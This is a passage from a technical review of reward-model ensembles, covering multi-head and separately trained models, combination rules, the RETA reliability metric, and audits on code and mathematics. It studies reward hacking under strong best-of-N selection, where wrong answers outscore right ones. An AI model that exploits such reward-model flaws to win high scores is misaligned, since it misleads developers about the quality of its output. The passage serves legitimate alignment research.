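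The effect of averaging heads depends largely on whether the training loss applies to their mean score or to each head separately. With a loss on the mean score, plain gradient descent gives every head the same update, so the heads keep their initial differences and their mean learns like a single head with a lower learning rate. If each head has its own loss, the heads can receive different updates, and the backbone has to learn features that suit several sets of weights at once. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) reports that when image classifiers were trained with a loss on their averaged probabilities, the weaker members received smaller updates and the members' predictions stayed similar.

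Heads on a frozen backbone tend to converge even when they have separate losses. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studied linear predictors trained with the logistic loss, which Bradley-Terry training also uses. If some set of weights can fit every training label, gradient descent turns the weights very slowly towards one particular direction. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that this direction does not depend on the starting weights. If the labels are too noisy for a perfect fit, the loss normally has a single lowest point, and every head moves towards it. The remaining differences between heads come largely from their random starting weights and from stopping training early.

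Some designs therefore add diversity on purpose. *RewardUQ* includes a loss term that keeps each head's weights near their random starting values. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds the output of a random network to each head. This output must be strong enough to make the heads differ without overwhelming what they learned. In that paper, going from 10 heads to 100 raised average best-of-16 accuracy on four multimodal benchmarks only from 56.1% to 56.6%, while results on a single benchmark typically varied by 0.4 to 1.3 points between training seeds.

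Averaging nonlinear heads does not reduce them to one head of the same size. If each head is a small neural network with a hidden layer, the mean of five heads equals one head with a hidden layer five times as wide, which can represent functions that none of the five could.

Combining linear heads in ways other than averaging can also produce a score that no single linear head can. Suppose two heads score an answer as f and −f, where f is a single feature. Their mean is always 0, but their minimum is −|f|, which falls as f moves away from 0 in either direction and so is not linear. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used the minimum of three linear heads, so their design computes something a single linear head cannot. The variance across linear heads is also nonlinear, since it is a quadratic function of the features.

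In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the mean of linear heads but warned that sharing a backbone may considerably limit the ensemble's diversity. In another version, they gave each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the backbone. Each member then has its own features, so no single linear head can replace the mean.

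Separately trained models also have their own features, but averaging them may still amount to using one larger model. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves this for simplified neural networks with random features, where only the last layer is trained. If each member has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, and a finite ensemble comes close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. The result is only suggestive for fine-tuned reward models, because their features are not random.

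### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

Members' scores for an answer differ only through their private errors. In the equal-variance model, the average variance of the scores around their mean is

average disagreement = (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ)σ²

The disagreement and the variance of the mean's error add up to exactly σ². For the five heads, the disagreement is 0.08σ² and the mean's error variance is 0.92σ². For the three separate models, they are 0.33σ² and 0.67σ². Subtracting the disagreement from σ² gives the error variance that averaging leaves, but measuring σ² requires knowing the answers' true quality.

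Afrin and Shihab proved that the scores alone cannot determine the error that all members share. For any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the candidates, adding h to every answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes the shared error by h but leaves every score the same. Anything calculated from the scores, including the mean, the minimum and the disagreement, therefore stays the same too.

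Suppose three reward models score the long answer claiming that 91 is prime at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. These scores are equally consistent with an excellent answer that all three scored almost perfectly and a terrible answer, with a true quality of −1, that all three overrated by about 4. Only outside evidence, such as the factorisation 91 = 7 × 13, can distinguish the two cases.

Human grades or an exact checker can supply evidence about shared error. Another learned judge can also help, but its own noise looks like shared error and must be corrected for. Without such evidence, the analysis has to assume some structure in the errors, and its conclusion depends on whether that assumption holds. High disagreement among the heads or models doesn't necessarily make their average inaccurate, because independent errors produce a lot of disagreement but largely cancel when averaged.

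Disagreement could still be useful for choosing training data. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a pilot with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without running reinforcement learning against a reward model. Across three training seeds, models trained on high-disagreement prompts scored an average of 0.023 higher with an outside judge than models trained on random prompts. The 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not establish whether choosing prompts this way helps.

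### Tests on simulated and real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their bounds in simulation. They combined 1, 2, 4 or 8 members with six correlations from 0 to 0.9 and with 2 to 32 candidates, for a total of 120 settings with 50,000 prompts each. Quality and errors were Gaussian and independent of each other. The bounds held in every setting but were loose. The winner's average overstatement and its average shortfall from the best candidate were at most 56% and 12% of their respective bounds.

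Overoptimisation cannot occur with such errors. If quality has variance 1, the winner's expected quality is M/√(1 + v), where M is the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws. At N = 32, the winner's expected quality would be 2.07 with a perfect scorer, 1.46 with a single model with σ = 1, 1.49 with the illustrative five heads and 1.60 with the three separate models.

In a test on real models, two small language models wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, and a reward model outside the panel stood in for true quality on 200 test prompts. Pairs of reward models from the DeBERTa family had an effective number of only 1.09 to 1.16, while a panel of four from three families reached about 1.5. Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the four-model panel reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other, but reduced the winner's shortfall from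 the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. Some of this gain may come from adding better models rather than from averaging.

A second audit removed that doubt by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. About 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among their 32 candidates.

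| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

The mean of five beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The minimum and the penalty each beat the mean by one problem, which is no evidence of a real difference. The audit used at most 32 candidates, so it provides little evidence about selection from hundreds. Afrin and Shihab tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, but 80 graded pairs of answers were far too few. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

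### Mean, minimum and penalty

The same scoring mistakes lead to different errors in the combined score under each of the three rules. The table shows these errors for five members who score an answer correctly apart from the mistakes listed. The penalty is 0.5 times the variance of their scores.

| Members' errors | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member 2 too high | +0.4 | 0 | +0.08 |
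| One member 5 too high | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| One member 2 too low | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.72 |
| Four members 2 too high | +1.6 | 0 | +1.28 |
| All five 2 too high | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Averaging five members' scores cuts the effect of any one member's error to a fifth, whether the score is too high or too low, so a good answer is seldom rejected because of one low score.

Taking the minimum protects against overestimates, but one low score can cause a good answer to be rejected, such as a correct proof by a method that was rare in one member's training data. Adding members makes this more likely. If private errors are Gaussian and equally wide for all answers, the minimum is a noisier version of the mean. With five members, it keeps 45% of a single member's private variance, while the mean keeps 20%. The minimum becomes useful when private errors are wider on bad answers, because it lowers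 each score by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of private error, so bad answers lose more than good ones. This counters best-of-N's tendency to select answers with widely scattered scores.

The penalty treats overestimates and underestimates the same way. In the table, a member that overrates an answer by 5 lowers the answer's combined score by 1, so a good answer can lose because one member scored it too high. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to change too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoided this scaling problem by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and found no significant difference from the plain mean.

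When most error is shared, the choice between rules matters little. With ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of a head's private error is only about a third of that of its total error, so the heads show little disagreement for the minimum or the penalty to use. More elaborate rules face the same limit. Kohli found that established methods for weighting judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. But Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the penalty beat the mean in simulations with noisy labels, so even members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can disagree enough for the choice of rule to matter.

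## Large pools of answers graded by a separate judge

A multi-head model could in theory do worse among the answers it ranks highest, but only an experiment can show whether a real one does. Testing this requires hundreds of answers to each prompt and a judge other than the reward model to grade them. Chen and colleagues built a pool of answers graded this way and used it to compare their five-head model with a matching single-head model.

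They preferred this to the more common test of training a language model against each reward model and judging the result. Reinforcement learning runs are slow to tune, one run may not be typical, and the KL penalty can hide a reward model's faults.

### The RETA metric

RETA stands for "reliability at η". It is the average grade of the fraction η of answers that a reward model scores highest, divided by the average grade of all answers to the same prompt. If Q(u) is the average grade at position u of the reward model's ranking and μ is the overall average, then for one prompt

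RETA(η) = (1/(ημ)) ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − η to 1

The reported value is the mean over all prompts, and choosing answers at random gives 1. A reliable reward model's RETA should keep rising as η shrinks. If it starts to fall, the model's highest scores stop being trustworthy at that point.

Dividing by the average makes the metric depend less on which prompts are in the benchmark. Without the division, RETA fell as the language model's answers to a prompt became less predictable. With it, RETA varied much less. The division also gives a one-point gain more weight when the average is low, since raising a grade from 2 to 3 counts as a gain of 50% and raising one from 8 to 9 counts as 12.5%. Gui and colleagues later defined nearly the same quantity, but subtracted the average instead of dividing by it.

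Each value of η in RETA corresponds roughly to a value of N in best-of-N. The winner of N samples is equally likely to be anywhere above the runner-up in the ranking, so its expected quality is the average quality of all answers above the runner-up. Those answers make up 2/(N + 1) of the ranking on average, so RETA(1/4) corresponds roughly to best-of-7 and RETA(1/32) to best-of-63. For the invented models in the earlier example, RETA(1/4) is 1.39 for A and 1.30 for B, while RETA(1/32) is 0.96 for A and 1.39 for B. RETA can therefore detect a flaw confined to the top 2% of answers if η is small enough.

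To estimate RETA from 256 graded answers, Chen and colleagues draw n of them at random, take the top ηn by score, and divide their average grade by the average grade of all 256. They repeat this 200 times for each n from about 121 to 202, which is 3 to 5 times 256^(2/3), and average the results. The exponent comes from statistical theory on estimating quantiles by resampling, and they set the multipliers by experiment. They also proved that RETA converges to a fixed value as the pool grows, provided the grades are bounded.

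Resampling smooths the estimate but adds no new grades. Each draw uses only four to six answers per prompt at η = 1/32, and one or two at η = 1/128.

### One hundred prompts and ten reward models

The main benchmark has 100 prompts from the test set of Anthropic's public helpfulness data, chosen by an algorithm that favours prompts unlike one another. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote 256 answers to each. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with a reference answer and graded it from 1 to 10 for correctness and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues sampled ten grades per answer and used the mean. Grading all 25,600 answers cost $199, and the same grades can be reused to test other reward models on this pool at no extra grading cost.

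Five of the ten reward models were public and had 0.3 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues built the other five from Llama 2 7B, using about 43,000 Anthropic preference pairs. Three had a single head and differed in learning rate, batch size or maximum text length. The five-head model used the same settings as the third single-head model. The ensemble combined the outputs of the three single-head models, so its members shared a backbone and training data.

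The table gives average accuracy separately for test pairs from Anthropic's data and for new pairs, which are freshly generated answers that GPT-4 compared.

| Reward model | Accuracy, test pairs | Accuracy, new pairs | RETA(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 77.7% | 1.063 |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 71.7% | 72.9% | 1.061 |
| Single head 1 | 75.0% | 73.5% | 1.057 |
| Five heads | 74.3% | 69.3% | 1.056 |
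| Ensemble of three | 74.8% | 73.4% | 1.056 |
| Single head 3 (twin) | 71.5% | 68.5% | 1.055 |
| Single head 2 | 74.7% | 72.6% | 1.054 |
| Ziya-7B | 65.7% | 68.9% | 1.039 |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 60.8% | 1.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 63.0% | 1.032 |

Ranking by GPT-4's own grades gives a RETA(1/4) of 1.184. This ceiling is slightly inflated because the same grades select and evaluate the answers. Even so, Starling-7B achieved only about a third of the possible gain over random choice.

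### High accuracy and low reliability

RAFT-3B ordered 83% of the test pairs correctly, over eight points more than any other model, but came second from last on RETA(1/4). Its developers trained it specifically for the Anthropic helpfulness data, and Chen and colleagues suspect that test examples leaked into its training. Its 61% accuracy on new pairs, the lowest of the ten models, supports this suspicion.

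The RAFT-3B result is therefore a reason to distrust contaminated tests more than average accuracy itself. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy and RETA(1/4) is 0.12 for the test pairs and 0.85 for the new pairs. RETA(1/4) reflects fairly weak selection, but accuracy on new pairs also has a rank correlation of 0.72 with how highly GPT-4 placed each model's single top choice. In this study, average accuracy predicted reliability well when measured on pairs of new answers but poorly when measured on pairs from an old public dataset.

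Chen and colleagues also report accuracy on all pairs within the benchmark pool, but dismiss this measure because Ziya-7B does well on it and badly on RETA. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Ziya-7B scores 72% and RAFT-3B 43%, which is worse than guessing, yet the two models place nearly the same share of the answers GPT-4 judged best in the top half of their rankings (70% and 68%).

### A small model at both ends of the curve

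DeBERTa-0.3B, by far the smallest model, had a higher RETA than Starling-7B, the other leading model, when the fraction η was above about one third. It fell behind Starling-7B at smaller fractions, and its RETA fell as η approached zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small model can separate good answers from bad ones but lacks the capacity to tell the best answers apart.

Size is only one possible explanation, because the two models also differ in architecture and training data. Ziya-7B's curve also turned down, despite its 7 billion parameters.

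Another benchmark graded by the same version of GPT-4 Turbo gives more evidence that a larger backbone doesn't guarantee a better reward model. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from 14 language models to real users' prompts. Its best-of-N test requires a reward model to score one good answer above every worse answer on a list. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model passed 58.5% of these tests for helpfulness, compared with 62.6% for the 7-billion version. It also did worse on ordinary pairs (76.3% against 78.2%).

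The two measures also largely agree in the *RMB* results. The eight scalar reward models rank in the same order by pairwise accuracy on helpfulness as by best-of-N, except that two models 0.1 points apart swap places. But the best-of-N lists put little selection pressure on a reward model, so this agreement does not extend to the top 1% of a large pool.

### The five-head comparison

The five-head model beat its counterpart by 2.9 points on the test pairs and by 0.8 points on the new pairs. Its RETA was also higher for every fraction η of the answers down to 1/32, but it was lower for smaller fractions and declined as η approached zero. Chen and colleagues concluded that the multi-head design might be more vulnerable to reward hacking under strong selection.

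Average accuracy would hide this reversal, but the evidence for it is thin. The top 1/32 of a pool of 256 is eight answers, so the evidence comes from at most eight answers per prompt. Chen and colleagues plotted standard errors across prompts and noted that the estimates get noisier as η shrinks, but they did not report a test of the difference between the two models.

The grades allow a rough estimate of the noise. If grades within a prompt are roughly Gaussian, GPT-4's own RETA(1/4) of 1.184 implies a standard deviation of about 14% of the average grade. The difference between two models' average grades over 100 prompts then has a standard error of up to about 0.003 for the top 64 answers, 0.007 for the top eight and 0.02 for the single top answer. Overlap between the models' choices would reduce these figures, while differences in how well each model handles particular prompts would increase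 them. The five-head model's lead at the top quarter was 0.002, which is within the noise. All ten reward models were within 0.03 of each other there, so a gap between designs would have to be unusually large to show up reliably in the single top answer.

Other measures differ on where the lead ends. Chen and colleagues counted how many of the 64 answers that GPT-4 rated highest were also near the top of each reward model's ranking.

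| Share of GPT-4's top 64 found in | Five heads | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Top 128 | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Top 64 | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Top 32 | 22.5% | 23.0% |

By this count, the five-head model is already slightly behind at the top quarter, but only by about one eighth of an answer per prompt, so the two models are practically level. When GPT-4 compared each model's top 64 answers with its own answer to the prompt, the win rates were 29.95% for the five-head model and 30.01% for its twin.

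### First choice and second choice

A more serious problem appears when the reward model's second choice is used instead of its first. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues took GPT-4's rank for the reward model's top answer, then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks across prompts. A reward model that always picks GPT-4's favourite scores 1, and picking at random scores about 0.02 if no grades tie. They then repeated the calculation for each reward model's second choice.

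| Reward model | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single head 1 | 0.121 | 0.087 |
| Single head 2 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Single head 3 (twin) | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Five heads | 0.051 | 0.094 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.122 | 0.072 |
| DeBERTa-0.3B | 0.055 | 0.069 |

The five-head model ranks 9th of the ten on its first choice and 2nd on its second. On a related measure that discounts low ranks more gently, it ranks 7th and 2nd. Its second choices are better than its twin's on both measures.

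If the five-head design inflated the scores of bad answers, its second choices should usually be worse too, unless the flaw affects only about one answer in 256. Chance is a simpler explanation. Each additional prompt on which a model picks GPT-4's top answer adds at most 0.01 to its average, so six prompts out of 100 could account for the gap between the five-head model's first choices and its twin's.

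The judge's grades don't reliably separate the best answers. Ranking by GPT-4's grades gives a second-choice score of 0.725, whereas a clear second place on every prompt would give 0.5. The higher score is consistent with the two best answers tying on 45 of the 100 prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the same problem even after averaging ten sampled grades from each of two Claude models. The averages tied on 27% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt for one model and 36% for the other.

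Chen and colleagues treat these jumps as a reason to prefer RETA, which averages over many answers, to any measure based on a single choice. Their argument is sound when RETA averages over a quarter of the pool, but at fractions below 1/32, the range of the finding about the five-head model, RETA also depends on a handful of answers.

DeBERTa-0.3B ranks 7th whether GPT-4 grades its first or second choice, so its decline is more credible than the five-head model's, though it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

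### One training run per design

Chen and colleagues trained each of their designs once, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of extra heads from random variation between training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this kind of variation by retraining a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with the same configuration. The new version ordered 15 to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt differently. Such changes could easily affect which of 256 answers ranks first.

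Ordinary training settings also affect accuracy. The three single-head models differ by up to 3.5 points on the test pairs, which is more than the five-head model gained over its single-head twin. The twin had the highest learning rate, the smallest batch size and the lowest test accuracy of the three, so it was easy to improve on. The other two single-head models were slightly more accurate than the five-head model.

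The update scheme is another possible cause, because an average of linear heads can differ from a single linear head only through training. Updating only two of the five heads at each step slows each head's learning and adds noise. Chen and colleagues did not train a five-head model that updates every head, which might behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier work on efficient ensembles did not find the same reversal. They trained three linear heads on a shared 7-billion-parameter backbone and selected the best of 50, 100 and 200 answers. Given the link between RETA and best-of-N, this corresponds to the top 1/25 to 1/100 of the ranking, which includes the fraction where Chen and colleagues' curves crossed. GPT-4 compared each selected answer with one from a GPT-3 baseline, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds. All their ensembles, including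 the shared-backbone one, had higher win rates than the single reward model throughout. Ensembles of separately trained models and of models with their own LoRA adapters did best.

The two experiments differ in the number of heads, the update scheme and the training data, so the later result could still reflect a real fault in one particular design. But together they give no good reason to expect that adding heads generally makes the highest-scoring answers worse. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a few points of extra accuracy from a multi-head design do not necessarily improve those answers.

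### The three-model ensemble

The ensemble stayed close to its best member along the whole RETA curve, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it seemed to mitigate reward hacking. At the top quarter its RETA was 1.0555, between its best member's 1.0567 and the members' average of 1.0551. At that fraction, the main benefit was that a developer would not need to know in advance which of the three models was best, though they differed very little.

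The ensemble ranked 2nd by its first choices, which were marginally better than those of any of its three members, but 6th by its second choices, which were worse than those of all three. Its apparent gain is therefore as doubtful as the five-head model's loss.

### Two-turn conversations

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark from MT-Bench, whose 80 two-turn tasks include reasoning and mathematics. They sampled 20 of the tasks, generated 256 answer pairs for each, and asked GPT-4 to put moderate emphasis on the second answer. Several reward models did no better than random choice, and some did worse. Neither the five heads nor the ensemble improved reliability.

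This benchmark has a fifth as many prompts as the first, so it is noisier. It also differs more from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained their five models only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, so the ensemble's members may share many of their errors on mathematics. A reward model's rank can also depend heavily on the type of prompt. Ziya-7B, one of the worst models on the first benchmark, came second here behind Starling-7B.

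### GPT-4 as the standard of quality

The judge's mistakes also affect every RETA value. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to compare 200 pairs of answers from their benchmark, and the same version of GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choices on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs. Their grading instructions differed from those used for RETA, so the figure is only a rough guide to how reliable RETA's grades are.

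Random mistakes by the judge mostly average out over many answers, but mistakes that the judge shares with a reward model do not. If both overrate long answers, for instance, a reward model that picks long answers gets a high RETA whatever their quality. Chen and colleagues support the metric with its close agreement with win rates, but GPT-4 made both sets of judgments. They acknowledge that the win rate is a form of RETA with a different grading scale. Human grades for a few hundred of the top answers would have been a stronger check.

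### Later work on top fractions

As of early December 2026, no published replication, reuse or criticism of the RETA study was known. Chen and colleagues say they released the code and benchmark, but the paper links to neither. They left the relation between RETA and reinforcement learning results for future work.

Later researchers have developed similar measures without citing RETA. Gui and colleagues use theirs to choose how many samples to draw. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rank all answers to all prompts in a single list, keep the top 30% and measure their quality. Developers select answers this way when they filter training data. The selection depends on how scores compare across prompts, which within-prompt accuracy and RETA both ignore. For example, adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the order of its answers unchanged, but may bring all of them into the top 30% of the combined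 list.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They trained reward models with and without a loss term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating, with five random seeds each. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term was more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but people had rated the answers it selected 0.118 points lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The ratings were lower for every seed. A 0.6-billion-parameter backbone gave a similar result.

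They also took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt comparison unchanged, so accuracy, RETA and the best-of-N choice stayed the same. The average rating of the selected answers still fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

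## Answers whose quality is already known

Chen and colleagues relied on GPT-4's grades, so their results could not reveal a mistake that GPT-4 shared with a reward model. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem, because researchers can run a program against its tests or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Researchers can also insert a fault into a good answer, so that they know which version is better. Evaluations of both kinds now cover reward models from 0.6 billion to 340 billion parameters, which allows some comparison of sizes and model families.

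### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on PPE, a public collection of answers. Four chat models (Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) wrote the answers, 32 to each of about 500 prompts per task. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science, questions from many academic subjects, short Python programs, and instructions with exact requirements. For each reward model and task, Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the share among all 32.

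Of the 65 results, six were negative, meaning the top four answers were right less often than average. All six came from the Python task, MBPP+.

| Reward model | Right-wrong pairs ordered correctly | Top four minus all 32 (points) | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
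| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

A best N of 1 means a developer would do better picking a program at random than using the scores. With InternLM2-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs is correct 17 points less often than a random one. Eurus-7B is the only model with a statistically supported rise and fall in accuracy, which peaks at N = 2 and drops 5.9 points by N = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0).

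Gui and colleagues also used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and tested it on the other half. The limit clearly helped for Eurus-7B, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B. For Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, the gains were not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it is less certain that these two models fail.

These models have low accuracy on code in general, not only at the top of the ranking. Four of the six order fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and the other two do barely better than chance. Measuring ordinary accuracy on code would have revealed the problem, but an average over all five tasks could have hidden it.

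The highest-scoring wrong programs were not obviously broken. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python, 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, and 13 points less likely to include examples or tests. These are correlations across one shared pool of programs, so they do not establish what caused the high scores.

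The results also depend on which chat model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 8B had written them and 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. The other five reward models' top picks were also better than average for some chat models and worse for others. A developer who switches to a new language model therefore can't assume that an earlier test of the reward model still holds.

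### Size and family in the audit

Nemotron-340B, nearly five times as large as the next largest model in the audit, failed on code, while three models with 8 billion parameters (ArmoRM, Athene-8B and OffsetBias) did not. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model lost almost four times as much as the 1.8-billion one, but the 20-billion one did not fail. Starling-34B also did not fail, although its smaller relative did.

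The last two comparisons don't establish that a large enough backbone fixes the problem within a family. The InternLM2 models rank differently in the *RMB* benchmark of helpfulness, where the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one. The audit also compares finished products, whose developers chose different backbones, preference data and training settings. Nemotron-340B's failure shows that size does not guarantee reliability, but the audit can't show what a larger backbone would do if everything else stayed the same.

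The audit found no failure in 59 results, but it used only 32 answers per prompt, so it can't detect a flaw in the top 1% of a larger pool. It did detect a deliberately crude scoring rule based on verbosity, which had negative results on all five tasks.

### Starling on helpfulness and on code

Starling-RM-7B-alpha, the model that failed on Python, also led Chen and colleagues' helpfulness benchmark, where it is called Starling-7B. Its lead over DeBERTa-0.3B on RETA(1/4) was too small to mean much. But GPT-4 preferred the 64 answers Starling scored highest to GPT-4's own answer 32.9% of the time, two percentage points more than for any other reward model.

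The two results are compatible because the helpfulness benchmark used GPT-4 to judge replies to everyday requests, while the audit checked whether programs were correct. A reward model can identify helpful replies without being able to identify working code. Its rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on a different task.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had searched the same model for text with extreme scores and found very little to exploit. Best-of-N can still fail without extreme scores, because a wrong program only has to score slightly higher than the right ones.

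### Changing only the reward model's input

Gui and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and changed only the text given to the reward model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school problems (GSM8K). Four reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored them. When the input contained the question and answer in their normal places, none of the four showed a statistically supported fall up to N = 256 on either set.

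The researchers then removed the question and submitted the answer alone, as if it were a user's message. On this input, Tulu-3 8B did best on MATH-500 at N = 4 and lost 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). To find out why, they tried two more inputs that kept the normal layout but replaced the question, one with a placeholder and the other with the question from another problem. They tested these on Tulu-3 8B and on Skywork-Qwen3-4B, a reward model from version 2 (V2) of the Skywork family. In the table, "top 1%" is the share of answers that are right among the top-scoring 1%, minus the share among all answers.

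| Input | Tulu accuracy | Tulu top 1% (points) | Skywork accuracy | Skywork top 1% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 81.2% | +8.4 |
| Answer alone, as a user message | 58.1% | −3.1 | 79.9% | +10.1 |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +4.9 | 79.2% | +8.9 |
| Another problem's question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 63.9% | +0.5 |

With the placeholder, the top 1% stayed well above average and the fall at large N was no longer statistically supported. If the missing question had caused Tulu's failure, the placeholder should have caused it too, so the change in the chat layout is likely part of the cause. Formatting the input wrongly could therefore make a sound reward model unreliable, even if its weights are unchanged.

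Tulu's accuracy on GSM8K was even lower with the answer alone, at 56.9%, but the fall at large N was only 0.2 points and not significant. Conditions with similar accuracy can therefore give very different results under strong selection. A general preference for long answers can't explain all the failures, because the top 1% of answers in Tulu's failing condition were slightly shorter than the rest. In the audit, however, the top-scoring wrong programs were longer than other wrong programs.

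The three Skywork models in this experiment improved with size. On MATH-500 with the normal input, the 1-, 3- and 4-billion-parameter models ordered 74.6%, 77.2% and 81.2% of pairs correctly, and their best N was 24, 160 and 256. This trend is not purely an effect of size, because the largest Skywork model starts from a Qwen backbone and the two smaller ones start from Llama. Tulu, the largest of the four reward models, had the lowest accuracy.

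### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, from an existing dataset with 10,000 answers per problem. The dataset covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics, with some competitive programming. They scored every answer with six reward models. Four were Skywork V2 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The other two, RAMO and a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI), had 8 billion parameters each.

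In their theory, selection eventually fails if scores vary more among wrong answers than among right ones. The table gives the standard deviation of scores on wrong answers divided by that on right answers, calculated from the variances they report. The column headings name the problem set and the language model that wrote the answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Pythia 12B |
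|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.67 | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 1.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Allen AI 8B | 1.87 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| RAMO 8B | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1.37 |

Scores are more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones in 16 of the 18 cases. Both exceptions come from Skywork-Qwen3-4B, though its scores on GSM8K are much more spread out for wrong answers. The ratio shows no steady trend with size among the three Qwen-based models, and it varies at least as much between columns as between reward models.

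The same pattern appears within individual problems. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and in 71% of cases they had both the higher average and the narrower spread. In the Gaussian version of the theory, selection would first help and eventually fail in those 71% of cases. Yet accuracy over the whole dataset was still rising at N = 8,192, the largest N in the published results. It fell steeply only in the cases that Yano and colleagues set apart as reward hacking.

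| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, highest | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 16.3% (N = 256) | 3.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% (N = 512) | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% (N = 256) | 4.9% |
| Allen AI 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% (N = 32) | 5.7% |

More samples help overall, but on some problems they make a right answer much less likely, which the overall figures hide. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model gained most overall, but in its hacking cases it fell almost as far as the 1.7-billion model. The 4-billion model fell least, which fits its narrower spread on wrong answers to MATH problems. The hacking cases differ between reward models, so the last two columns do not rank the models fairly.

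The fall in those columns partly results from how the cases were grouped, since a group of hacking cases has to show a decline. At the last step, a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will also usually contain the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the outcome for each problem largely depends on whether that one answer is right.

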